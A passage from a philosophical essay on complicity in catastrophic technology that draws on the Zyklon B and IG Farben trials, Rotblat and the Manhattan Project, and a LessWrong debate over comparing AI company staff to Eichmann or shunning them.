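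Most of the evidence against Tesch came from his own office. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, said that in 1942 he had read Tesch's account of a meeting with army leaders. They had complained that burying the Jews they shot was unhygienic, and proposed using gas instead. According to Sehm, Tesch had recommended the method he used against vermin and agreed to train SS men in it. Sehm made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered reading that the gas could be used on people. Another said Tesch had told her that this was already happening, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of these accounts.

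Stirling thought the strongest part of the case was the inference that a man like Tesch "must have known every little thing about his business". There was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew the gas was used for murder, so the court could only infer it from his position. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, for as many as 200 days a year, and he earned a commission on profits, which gave him a reason to watch the sales. His lawyer replied that a huge camp needed so much gas for delousing that the amount used for murder would not have stood out. This serious argument makes Weinbacher's conviction look less secure than Tesch's.

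Unlike Weinbacher, who said he had never been inside a camp, Drosihn had been inside several and had inspected delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück. He claimed to have told Tesch that he had seen things in the camps contrary to human dignity. But Stirling asked whether anything showed that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz. If he could not, no knowledge of how the gas was used could make him guilty. The court acquitted him.

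The court gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether it doubted Drosihn's knowledge or his power. Stirling's test fits the causal view of complicity better than Kutz's. If Drosihn had known about the murders, he would have been doing his part in a firm that he knew was supplying the murderers, and Kutz could hold him accountable for that. On the causal view, he is an accomplice only if his own work helped the SS get or use the gas, and the evidence showed him working on ships and delousing chambers.

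Weinbacher's lawyer complained that nobody had charged Sehm or the stenographer who read Tesch's report, although both said they had known too. Presumably neither could have cancelled an order. By Stirling's standard, Larkfield's cook would be acquitted even if he had read many of the founder's interviews. The safety researcher might be acquitted too if he has no say in whether the company releases a model. But he would then lose one of the better reasons for staying at the company, which is that he might prevent harm.

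### Thirteen convictions at Nuremberg

IG Farben was a chemical combine with nearly 190,000 staff by 1942. During the war it built a plant for synthetic rubber and fuel near the Auschwitz camp, partly with prisoners' labour. In August 1947, 23 of its leading men went on trial in Nuremberg. The three judges were all Americans, and the historian Lindner identifies them as two men from state supreme courts and the dean of a law school, Paul Hebert. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948) sets out these verdicts:

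| Charge | Accused | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and waging aggressive war | 23 | 0 |
| Plundering property in occupied countries | 23 | 9 |
| Slave labour, and supplying gas and drugs for use on prisoners | 23 | 5 |
| Membership of the SS | 3 | 0 |
| Conspiracy to wage aggressive war | 23 | 0 |

The judges convicted 13 of the IG Farben defendants and acquitted 10 of all charges. Fritz ter Meer was the only defendant convicted of both plunder and slave labour. The sentences ranged from eighteen months to eight years.

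Farben also owned 42.5% of Degesch, the company that marketed Zyklon B, and three of the accused sat on the Degesch board. The judges found that the board seldom met, received uninformative reports and had little influence over Degesch's manager. The manager testified that he had learned of the killings in 1943, under an oath of secrecy, and had kept the secret. The judges also held that large deliveries to concentration camps did not prove guilty knowledge, because crowded camps need insecticide. A similar argument had failed to save Weinbacher. Both verdicts may be right, because Weinbacher ran his firm for much of the year, whereas Farben's men only sat on a board. Even so, the verdicts depended heavily on how readily each court would infer what a man knew from the post he held.

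Larkfield's investor is in much the same position as those directors, except that the founder has announced the danger publicly. The tribunal required proof that a director knew, so a similar court might acquit the investor, even though Lepora and Goodin would blame her for never asking.

The judges acquitted Farben's managers of the charge of aggressive war, worried about where guilt would end. The managers had helped to arm Germany, but farmers had also fed the army, and housewives had saved fat for munitions. The judges could find no rational place to draw a line below the leaders who had planned the war, and they classed the managers as "followers and not leaders". Hebert agreed to the acquittals partly out of deference to earlier verdicts, though he thought the evidence was very close.

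It is strange to put the head of a chemical combine in the same class as a housewife. Lepora and Goodin would distinguish them by how essential each one's contribution was. But a criminal court has to convict or acquit, and the judges feared that a lower standard would condemn most of the German people. Someone who only assigns blame can avoid this problem, because blame comes in degrees.

### Orders, threats and initiative

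The managers answered the charge of slave labour mainly by pleading necessity. The government had set their production quotas and assigned their workers, and it threatened those who disobeyed with a concentration camp or death. The judges accepted that an executive who openly refused would have faced "prompt and drastic retaliation". They applied a test from the earlier trial of the main Nazi leaders, "whether moral choice was in fact possible". A defendant lost the defence if he was himself responsible for the order, went beyond what it required, or acted on his own initiative.

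Most of the verdicts on this charge depended on whether the defendant had taken the initiative in obtaining forced labour. Farben's officials freely chose the Auschwitz site after weighing several advantages, including the supply of prisoners, and the company paid for a camp to house them. Because the Auschwitz commandant had been reluctant to send prisoners to the site, the judges inferred that Farben's own people had asked for them. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS sent many of them to the gas chambers. Carl Krauch, who allocated labour across the chemical industry, wrote in January 1944 that "the initiative displayed by my staff" in finding workers must not be repressed. The judges convicted Krauch and four men who had planned, built or supervised the plant. They acquitted managers who had used forced labour elsewhere, because the evidence did not show that these men had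 sought it.

Hebert would have convicted 20 of the 23 defendants. He accepted that the terror was real, but he thought it had not driven these men's actions, because they wanted the workers anyway. He adds in his written dissent, which the Mazal Library reproduces, that Farben had largely set its own quotas.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt later made a similar point in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), using an imaginary case. Somebody stands ready to force a man to do something if he hesitates. The man does it without hesitating, so nobody forces him, and he is responsible for the act although he could not have avoided it. A threat excuses a person only if it is the reason he acts. On that principle, Hebert was right and his colleagues asked the wrong question, though his approach requires a court to decide what 20 men would have done under a milder government.

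No AI company faces anything like this. The fear of losing customers to a rival is real pressure, but a founder still has a moral choice. And a company that lobbies against safety rules can hardly blame that pressure if the rules would have bound its rivals too.

### Why Joseph Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Tesch and the managers of IG Farben served a government that was already committing murder. The scientists who built the atomic bomb were trying to defeat that government, and many of them had excellent reasons to start work on it.

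Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium might cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. After Germany overran Poland, he decided that if Hitler could have the bomb, the only way to stop him from using it was for his enemies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes an essay in which Rotblat says he never imagined that the Allies would use the bomb, even against Germany.

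Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, early in 1944. He soon saw that his fear of a German bomb was probably groundless, since Germany could not match the scale of the American effort. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked, but he kept working for months in case the Germans found a short cut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up on building a bomb long before, and he asked to leave. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

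In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains why other scientists stayed. Most often, they were curious to see whether the theory worked, and they meant to discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat says all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide. He was writing forty years later, and the contrast flatters him, but he also admits that he might behave the same way again in a similar war.

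Rotblat's departure did nothing to stop the bomb. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying. He refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had an effect because millions of people read his reasons, whereas Rotblat's colleagues could not discuss why he had left. Rotblat had more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

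### Protests from Chicago

Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the United States to first demonstrate it to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. America might then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that international control required. For that control, they suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. If agreement on control looked unlikely, they preferred to postpone even a demonstration, to delay the arms race.

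These arguments are mostly about American security, and the Franck Report says little about what the scientists owed to Japanese civilians. But the scientists who signed it did accept a new responsibility. They wrote that scientists had once been able to disclaim the uses others made of their discoveries, but could no longer do so because the danger was so much greater. They also felt obliged to speak because they knew of a peril "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

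James Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide to the Secretary of War put him off by telling him something untrue, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A panel of scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, then rejected the report's main proposal. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the panel's reason was that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender.

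A month later the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), addressed to Truman. They asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and that even then the President weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They did not rule out using the bomb. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*.

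Szilard had already answered the objection that protest was useless. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told his colleagues that many of them blamed individual Germans for keeping silent about their country's crimes. They rejected the excuse that protest would have achieved nothing, even though Germans who protested risked their liberty and their lives. The scientists, he wrote, risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He may have slightly underestimated that risk. Officials later listed the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks they did so to retaliate.

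By July, however, the scientists had little to bargain with. The first test took place the day before the date on the petition, and the army could now use the bomb without their help. They could have done the most to stop it before the work was finished, but that was when fear of Germany gave them their best reason to continue.

### Oppenheimer on responsibility

In November 1945 Oppenheimer told the scientists of Los Alamos why they had built the bomb. He mentioned the hope that people sickened by war would be ready to deal with atomic weapons, and the belief that no country was less likely than the United States to let them end in disaster. That belief is an early version of "better us than them". Oppenheimer accepted these reasons but said the real one was "an organic necessity", because a scientist cannot stop such work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which publishes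 the text as *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (1945), notes in its introduction that he justified the bomb as inevitable rather than apologising for it.

Rotblat had stopped working on the bomb, so the necessity Oppenheimer described was a very strong wish rather than necessity as the Nuremberg judges would define it. He came closer to admitting this at his security clearance hearing in 1954, when he said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said that was how it had been with the atomic bomb. In a 1947 lecture he had expressed guilt, saying that physicists "have known sin", but he did not say that they should have refused.

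### Whether it is wrong to design weapons

The philosopher John Forge argues in *Designed to Kill* (2012) that weapons research is wrong and that nothing justifies it. He begins with the ordinary rule that people may not harm others without a justification and extends it to those who provide the means of harm. Weapons deter and defend only because they can hurt people, so harm remains their basic purpose. Forge also argues that a researcher cannot justify her work by saying that her weapon will prevent more harm than it does. She cannot know this, because a design outlasts the war she made it for and she has no control over who will use it later or why.

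The history of the bomb supports him. Rotblat joined the project to deter Germany, but the United States dropped the first bombs on Japan, after Germany had surrendered. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and nuclear weapons still exist now that everyone who made the first ones has died.

But Forge's argument is weakest in the situation that Rotblat faced in 1939. Rotblat could not have known that Germany would abandon the bomb. If Hitler had obtained one while his enemies had none, he might have won the war. Even a modest chance of that was a strong reason to act, because refusing would have risked the freedom of Europe. Forge's point about designs that outlast their purpose also counts for much less when an enemy will soon have the same design, since refusing to work on it would not keep it out of the world.

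Rotblat later called his deterrence argument folly. He thought that Hitler, facing defeat in his bunker, would probably have ordered the destruction of London whatever the consequences for Germany. This judgment seems too harsh, because a threat that would have failed in the last week of the war might have worked for years before it.

The better criticism is that this defence applies only while a particular enemy may be close to a particular weapon, so those who rely on it have to keep checking whether he still is. Rotblat did so, if rather slowly, and few of his colleagues followed him. AI builders who point to their rivals have the same duty. Jakub Pachocki's argument that OpenAI needs smarter models to defend against other people's AI resembles Rotblat's. The important difference is that a bomb built as a deterrent could go unused, while a superintelligent system, if the critics of AI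 are right, could be dangerous as soon as a company trains it. In that case, each country or company that builds one as a defence adds to the danger.

### What people could know before the harm

Knowledge, control, freedom to refuse and purpose recur in these judgements, but not all of them were clear at the time. The courts could establish what Tesch and the Farben managers had known only after the war, when they had witnesses and captured papers. They also had to judge then how free the managers had been, by considering what the regime would have done to someone who refused. Control was easier to see at the time, since Drosihn's position in the firm was as clear in 1942 as in 1946. Purpose could change without any announcement. Scientists who had joined the bomb project to deter Germany ended up preparing an attack on Japan, and Rotblat heard Groves's view of the bomb's purpose only because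 they happened to dine at the same house.

With AI, several of these facts are on record before any catastrophe. The leading builders have published their estimates of the risk, and people like Coxon have shown that staff are free to leave. But the judges at Hamburg and Nuremberg knew that millions of people were dead, whereas anyone who judges Larkfield's founder today knows a good deal about what he believes and controls, but not whether the harm will ever come.

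## When a comparison with Nazis or other historical villains is a fair argument

Adolf Eichmann organised the trains that took Jews from much of Europe to the Nazi death camps. Israel tried him and hanged him in 1962. Some critics of AI companies compare the people who work there to Eichmann. The comparison is an insult, but it can also be a good argument, depending on what the speaker is trying to prove.

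### How an argument from analogy works

Someone who argues from analogy uses a case that people understand, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less certain one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form: the two cases share some known features, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, circle the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. Since the Earth has life, he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they do too.

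Reid's argument is weak because a planet can have all those features and still be too hot or too dry for life. Resemblances prove little unless they help to explain the feature the speaker wants to infer. Judges compare cases in this way. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a maker of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, since the maker could foresee that carelessness would hurt people and customers had no chance to inspect the drink. Another court later applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But when a faulty crane injured a workman, a court refused to apply it because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

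The lift case resembled the ginger beer case because the people involved stood in the same relation to each other, even though a lift looks no more like a bottle than a crane does. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds even if the things themselves are quite different. The fact that AI researchers wear no uniforms is therefore no objection to the Eichmann comparison. A difference counts against an analogy when it removes the reason for the conclusion, as the workman's knowledge did in the crane case.

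We can't yet count some features as similarities or differences, because nobody knows whether the target has them. The economist John Maynard Keynes called these the neutral analogy. For AI, they include the most important fact about Eichmann's work, the deaths of millions of people.

### What "like Eichmann" can mean

A person who says that AI researchers are like Eichmann may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

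| Claim | What the speaker has to show |
|---|---|
| They are as guilty as he was | They mean to kill on a vast scale, or do something equally bad, and have no better excuse |
| They fail to think about the consequences of their work, as he did | How they reason about their work, and that he really did fail in this way |
| They make the same excuses | They do use these excuses, and whatever made the excuses bad for him also applies to them |
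| Others may do to them what others might have done to him | They pose a similar threat, and nothing milder would stop it |

The third claim is the easiest to support. Suppose Larkfield's capabilities researcher tells a guest at a party that she only improves the training method and that other people decide what to do with the models. The guest replies that Eichmann also said he was only doing his job. If the guest means that this excuse is not enough by itself, he is right. But plenty of innocent people are only doing their jobs, so her words are no evidence that she resembles Eichmann in any other way. The other guests may also misunderstand the comparison and think he is making the first or fourth claim.

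### Why a ban on comparison would be a mistake

In June 2019 an American congresswoman described the detention camps on the country's southern border as concentration camps. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum responded with its *Statement Regarding the Museum's Position on Holocaust Analogies*, which rejects all analogies between the Holocaust and other events. Hundreds of scholars, many of them Holocaust historians, asked the museum to withdraw the statement. They say in *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, published in The New York Review of Books, that such a position "makes learning from the past almost impossible".

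The historian Peter Gordon lost relatives in the death camps and understands the wish to call the Holocaust unique. He argues in Bunk's *Why Historical Analogy Matters* that every person's suffering is unique, but historians can still compare the events that caused it. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Need for Analogy* (2020), he adds that a vow such as "Never Again" loses its meaning if nobody may compare the Holocaust with other events.

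This argument is especially strong when applied to engineers, managers and office workers. Germany lost the war, so its enemies captured the files and questioned the staff. Few other episodes have left such a full record of how people with ordinary careers came to take part in something monstrous, and how they justified it to themselves at the time. The record also includes people who refused. Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial, was struck by Denmark, where the population refused to help deport the Jews and the Germans stationed there then became reluctant to do it themselves. That case is worth studying for anyone who hopes refusal can spread through a workforce, but a ban on comparisons with Nazis would exclude it as well as the insults.

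Mike Godwin, an American lawyer, is famous for Godwin's law, a joke from about 1990 that as an online discussion grows longer, the probability of a comparison with Hitler or the Nazis approaches one. In *Do we need to update Godwin's Law*, Godwin (2018) argues that someone who waits until a wrong is as bad as the Holocaust before comparing the two has waited too long to prevent it. He cites Victor Klemperer, a German scholar who lived through the Nazi years and later saw that the first months had already contained everything that followed "in embryonic form". Godwin also points out that "not as monstrous as genocide" is a poor defence of any policy.

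### The exchange on LessWrong

Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI meet. He urged readers to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that they should also call the people building it evil, and the discussion soon turned to Eichmann.

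One commenter on Soares's post described Eichmann as "the ops lead for the Holocaust" and was comfortable calling him evil, even though he was apparently a good husband and father who generally kept to local norms. On this view, being decent in the rest of one's life is no defence. Another commenter wanted to reserve "evil" for people who would do harm in almost any setting. This commenter doubted that most AI staff are like that, and preferred to say they are probably "committing an atrocity". The commenter also thought that anyone who wrongly calls a person evil owes that person something significant.

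The sharpest dispute began when a commenter quoted a summary of Arendt's view of Eichmann, "careerism without moral evaluation of the consequences of one's work", and hinted that it sounded familiar. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. The researcher said that Eichmann had directed the killing of millions of real people, and that such talk gave AI staff no reason to engage with their critics. The commenter, who is also Jewish, then said openly that the phrase perfectly describes many people at the leading AI companies, and that refusing to learn any lesson from the Holocaust that might apply to oneself is extremely irresponsible.

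The researcher's distress does not show that the comparison is false, and the commenter is right that nobody's family history exempts them from it. But the charge of careerism is a claim about how people think, and the commenter gave no evidence for it. AI staff's public actions suggest that it is often wrong. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition about the dangers of their industry, and Joe Carlsmith published a long essay on whether he should join Anthropic at all. A critic can argue that Carlsmith reasoned badly, but he did consider the consequences. The charge fits Larkfield's investor much better, since she has sat on the board for years without asking about the risk.

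Thinking about the consequences does not excuse someone either. A researcher who has concluded that her work carries a one-in-ten risk of extinction, and continues because the pay is good, is more to blame than a colleague who has never considered the risk. So even when critics are right to condemn someone, Arendt's phrase may misdescribe the fault.

Another commenter argued that if their beliefs about AI are even remotely correct, people at the AI companies are committing the greatest atrocity in history. The claim is easy to support in terms of expected deaths. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing everyone alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. But causing a similar number of deaths does not make two people morally alike. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and transport ministers know that lower speed limits would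 save many of them. Within about six years the deaths outnumber the Jewish victims of the Holocaust, yet nobody thinks the ministers resemble Eichmann. They are not trying to kill anyone, and the public has a say in the rules.

### Arendt's Eichmann and Stangneth's

Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) introduced the phrase "the banality of evil" in its subtitle. Arendt saw Eichmann as a man who talked in clichés, wanted promotion and could not imagine how anything looked to someone else. Several psychologists had examined him before the trial and found no mental illness. One remarked that, after the examination, he felt less normal than Eichmann. Arendt thought that careerism and a need to belong explained Eichmann's conduct better than fanatical hatred did.

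Arendt held Eichmann responsible for his choice. She did not mean that anybody would have done the same in his place, and wrote that under terror "most people will comply but some people will not". She also did not think the crime was ordinary. Gordon reads the word "banal" as magnifying the horror, because it reminds people that human beings committed the crime.

Later scholars have challenged her portrait. David Cesarani points out in *Becoming Eichmann* (2006) that she watched Eichmann testify for at most four days and relied mainly on transcripts and recordings for the rest, so she missed the sessions in which he was most forceful. Bettina Stangneth presents the most damaging evidence in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). She studied notes that Eichmann wrote while hiding in Argentina, and interviews he gave there to Willem Sassen, a journalist who sympathised with the Nazis. Eichmann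 had no judges to persuade then, and Stangneth found a committed Nazi and antisemite who was proud of the decisions he had deliberately made. She concludes that he invented the pose of a faceless bureaucrat for the trial.

Arendt's defenders reply that she never denied Eichmann's antisemitism, and that she herself recorded his boasts about the killing. They think she was describing how little he reflected, which is compatible with hatred. That may vindicate part of her portrait, but it does not justify the way critics of AI use it. These critics cite Eichmann to show that someone can do immense evil without wanting to, merely by pursuing his career. If he wanted Jews dead, he is not an example of that. AI developers might still resemble him in a few habits, such as speaking in official phrases, but those habits would no longer explain what he did.

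The broader idea that ordinary people can do terrible things does not depend on Eichmann. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning, who also rejects Arendt's view of Eichmann, described how most of a battalion of policemen from Hamburg shot Jews in Poland, although their commander had offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. Historians also dispute how far antisemitism motivated these men. The managers of IG Farben are a closer match for people at a technology company, since the Nuremberg judges convicted some of them for seeking out forced labour to get a plant built. A critic who wants to warn AI staff about careerism would do better to cite them than Eichmann.

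### The case against Nazi comparisons

The philosopher Leo Strauss named the crudest version of the mistake *reductio ad Hitlerum*. In a 1953 sentence quoted in The New Criterion, he says that a view is not refuted by the fact that Hitler happened to share it. Hitler opposed smoking, for example, but that doesn't make it wrong to oppose smoking. Similarly, some Nazis dreamed of a superior kind of human being and some AI enthusiasts dream of minds superior to ours, but this alone does not show what is wrong with building such minds. A comparison with Eichmann avoids Strauss's objection only if the speaker identifies something that made Eichmann's conduct wrong.

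In the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mike Godwin*, Godwin says that trivial comparisons with the Nazis obscure how traumatic the period was. He recalls that people used to compare their enemies with Attila the Hun, whose name now means very little to anyone. Godwin wants a fair comparison to start a conversation rather than end one, though people often misuse his law as a rule that whoever mentions the Nazis has lost the argument.

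The historian Samuel Moyn objects to comparisons between Donald Trump and the fascists of the 1930s, and two of his complaints apply to AI. Bunk includes the first, that a comparison can spare people the trouble of analysing what is new. Nazi Germany had nothing like a machine that might escape everyone's control, including its maker's. Moyn also complains that people who predict doom can never be proved wrong. Bunk quotes him as saying that if disaster comes they were right, and if it does not, they say their warning prevented it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the catastrophe as certain, but it applies less to critics who say what evidence would change their minds, such as a tested method for controlling systems more capable than people.

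The most important difference is between murder and risk. Eichmann's purpose was to kill people, so his plan would have failed if his trains had arrived empty. Larkfield's plan will have worked if it trains its most powerful model and nobody dies. For its founder, the deaths would be a disaster that also killed him and everyone he loves.

An accident is a poor excuse, and nobody easily forgives a drunk driver who runs over a child. But that supports a comparison with drunk drivers, not with murderers. A reckless person might also stop if a critic proves that people will die, because she does not want that either, while the same proof will not stop someone who wants them dead.

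A villain comparison can also imply a conclusion that nobody has stated. Most people believe it was right to use force against the Nazis, so someone who accepts that AI builders are like Nazis may feel entitled to think it is right to use force against them too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American professor Ward Churchill called people who worked in the World Trade Center "little Eichmanns" and described their deaths as a penalty befitting their participation. He used the comparison to treat office workers as deserving death, without arguing what any of them had done or what killing them could prevent.

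History supports such a conclusion less than people assume. The Allies fought a government that was already invading its neighbours and murdering civilians, and that had abolished every lawful way of opposing it. A court heard evidence for months before it sentenced Eichmann for crimes he had already committed. In a country where courts are open and parliaments can pass laws, neither fact gives a private person authority to attack someone for running a risk.

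The LessWrong commenter who preferred to speak of an atrocity suggested legal action instead, writing that it would probably be reasonable for a body such as the United Nations to try to prosecute and imprison nearly everyone at the big AI companies. The commenter was unsure about punishing work that was legal at the time, but thought the Nuremberg trials might be a precedent. They are a weak precedent, because the Nuremberg defendants were tried for acts such as murder, enslavement and plunder, which ordinary people everywhere already knew to be crimes, whereas governments have openly encouraged companies to build AI. A ban that applied only from now on would avoid retroactive punishment.

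The Massachusetts Review's *Our America* distinguishes comparisons meant to mobilise people from those meant to help them understand, and says that anyone making a comparison should point out the important differences as well as the similarities. A speaker who wants to rouse a crowd has little reason to mention the differences. But when people who build potentially catastrophic technologies are compared to Nazis, the differences include that the builders have no wish to kill, and leaving such differences out could get somebody hurt.

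### Tobacco, leaded petrol and the bomb

Comparisons with less notorious people need the same checks. A researcher who improves AI capabilities at Anthropic wrote in the LessWrong thread that working at an AI company takes a smaller failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though its effects on the world could be much worse. The researcher believed that the work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. The researcher added that the world "would be a lot safer" if only evil people could end it.

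A critic of the industry called this special pleading, arguing that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The critic added that AI staff think better of themselves than of tobacco workers mainly because society has spent decades condemning tobacco.

The reply compares actual yearly deaths from tobacco with possible deaths from AI, but adjusting for probability does not help the researcher, because AI is still worse on harm. At a 1% risk, the expected deaths from AI are 80 million, which equals ten years of deaths from tobacco. AI is also worse on consent, because most smokers chose to start, though often when they were young and before they were addicted, while the public never chose the risk from AI.

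But the researcher's claim was about character, which depends on what a person believes and why. Someone who sells cigarettes today knows that they kill people when used as intended, and can point to few benefits. An AI researcher may believe, perhaps reasonably, that her work will save lives. The researcher later granted that, for somebody who shared the critic's beliefs, taking a typical job at an AI company would be worse than working in tobacco, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The comparison is therefore unfair to a builder who has good reasons to think the danger is tiny, but fair to Larkfield's founder, who puts it at one in ten, unless he has a defence that a cigarette maker lacks.

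The tobacco comparison can also be a charge of deceit. In 2006, an American court found that the leading cigarette companies had misled the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Leaders of AI companies have told the public that their product might kill everyone, which is close to the opposite. The charge would fit an AI company that hid the results of its own safety tests.

One commenter suggested replacing Eichmann with Thomas Midgley and Edward Teller. Midgley developed leaded petrol and, in the commenter's words, insisted that it "couldn't be dangerous" even when he saw evidence that it was. The comparison with him fits a builder who dismisses warnings better than one who issues them. The commenter thought Teller was simply fascinated by the engineering of ever larger hydrogen bombs. That may describe some AI researchers too, but Teller also raised the worry that a bomb might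 set fire to the air, and had it checked again before the first hydrogen bomb test. An AI company that took equal care over its worst case would deserve some credit.

Like AI builders, many of the atomic scientists feared that a worse power would get there first. That similarity is a good reason to hold AI builders to Rotblat's standard of checking whether the fear is still justified. It does not mean they share the guilt of whoever ordered the attack on Hiroshima, because the physicists were making a weapon for a government at war that intended to use it on people.

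A comparison that flatters builders can mislead as easily as one that insults them, and people are less likely to check it. When Altman likens his work to the Manhattan Project, he presents AI developers as brilliant people with a grave duty, and many listeners will remember that the project helped win a war. But no government ordered OpenAI to build superintelligence, and the company sells what it makes.

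### Eichmann and Larkfield's researcher, feature by feature

Suppose somebody says that Larkfield's capabilities researcher is like Eichmann. The researcher has read the founder's interviews, accepts his estimate of the risk, and could find another well-paid job within a month.

| Feature | Eichmann | The researcher | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the deportations to succeed, and took pride in the deaths | Wants useful machines, and would regard any deaths as a failure | No |
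| Knowledge | Knew that the people on the trains were going to their deaths | Knows that there may be a one-in-ten risk of extinction | In part |
| Certainty of harm | Certain, and already happening | Uncertain, and perhaps much smaller than she thinks | No |
| Consent | The victims were prisoners | Nobody asked the people at risk, though they can still vote and protest | In part |
| Legality | The regime he served approved of his work | Her work is legal, and elected governments could ban it | In part |
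| Power to refuse | Could have sought another post, but showed more initiative than his orders required | Can resign whenever she likes | Yes |

The claim of equal guilt fails on the first and third rows. Eichmann deliberately helped to murder millions of people, while she is risking a catastrophe that she hopes will not happen. If the founder's estimate is right, taking that risk may still be a very serious wrong, but it is recklessness rather than intentional murder.

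The claim that the researcher shares Eichmann's thoughtlessness fails because she has thought about the risk, and he probably had thought about what he was doing too. The claim that force against her is permitted also fails. Courts dealt with Eichmann after the murders, and nothing in the table shows that force would prevent a catastrophe or that lawful opposition could not.

The claim about excuses is partly right. Eichmann told the court that he had done his duty, had obeyed the law and could not have changed anything. The researcher might say that her work is legal and that the founder makes the decisions. These excuses fail for both of them, because a law that permits an act does not make it right, and both could have stopped doing their own part. The excuse that someone else would do the work is somewhat better for her than it would have been for Eichmann, because being replaceable never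 makes it permissible to help murder people.

The researcher still has to justify her own part in the work, whatever the law allows and whoever gives the orders. We can make that point without Eichmann by comparing her to a demolition worker who sets charges beside an open street. The worker also has a legal employer, a boss to blame and the freedom to quit, and the researcher could hear this comparison without concluding that the speaker wanted her dead.

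## Whether to condemn and shun the people who build it

A critic who believes that Larkfield's researcher is doing wrong still has to decide how to treat her. He can argue with her and stay her friend, or he can tell her that her work is indefensible and stop seeing her. People who agree about how dangerous AI is disagree about which he should choose, and about whether campaigners may chain a company's doors shut or go on hunger strike outside.

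### Geoffrey Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who wanted LessWrong readers to call AI developers evil, asks critics to denounce and ostracise the people who lead, staff, fund or defend the AI companies. He argues from moral psychology that people judge other people more readily than they judge market pressures or arms races, so a campaign that blames only "the race" gives the public nobody to hold responsible.

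Miller also thinks critics who hold back look insincere. A parent would denounce a man who threatened her children and rally the neighbours against him. If someone says AI companies are gambling with every child's life and then spends the weekend with their staff, listeners will assume he doesn't mean it. Miller suspects many critics are gentle because the staff are their friends and housemates.

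Finally, Miller argues that gentler methods have failed. For a decade, worried people talked to AI developers and took jobs inside the companies, while the technology advanced faster than the means of controlling it. He expects regulation to come too late as well. He thinks stigma could work sooner, by making investors wary, recruits scarce and the work embarrassing. When another commenter objected that this would polarise people, he agreed, and said the time to do it was while critics still had some leverage. But he would let staff who had felt the shame redeem themselves by leaving, telling the public what they saw and joining the opposition.

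The argument about sincerity is weaker than it looks. Joseph Rotblat thought it wrong to work on nuclear weapons once Germany had no bomb, then spent decades in courteous discussion with scientists who disagreed. Few people conclude from this that he wasn't serious. How a person treats wrongdoers depends partly on what she thinks will change their behaviour, so the dispute is mostly about whether stigma does that and whom it hurts.

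### The dispute over job listings

In 2024 critics asked 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, to take OpenAI off its job board. Miller has made the same demand about AI companies generally. He argues that listing an employer's jobs signals moral approval of the employer, and that a movement can't stigmatise an industry while sending it graduates.

Refusing to advertise a company's jobs is a mild form of opposition, because no company has a right to free advertising. The replaceability defence is also weaker here, because a recruiter that many graduates trust can influence most of the likely applicants at once.

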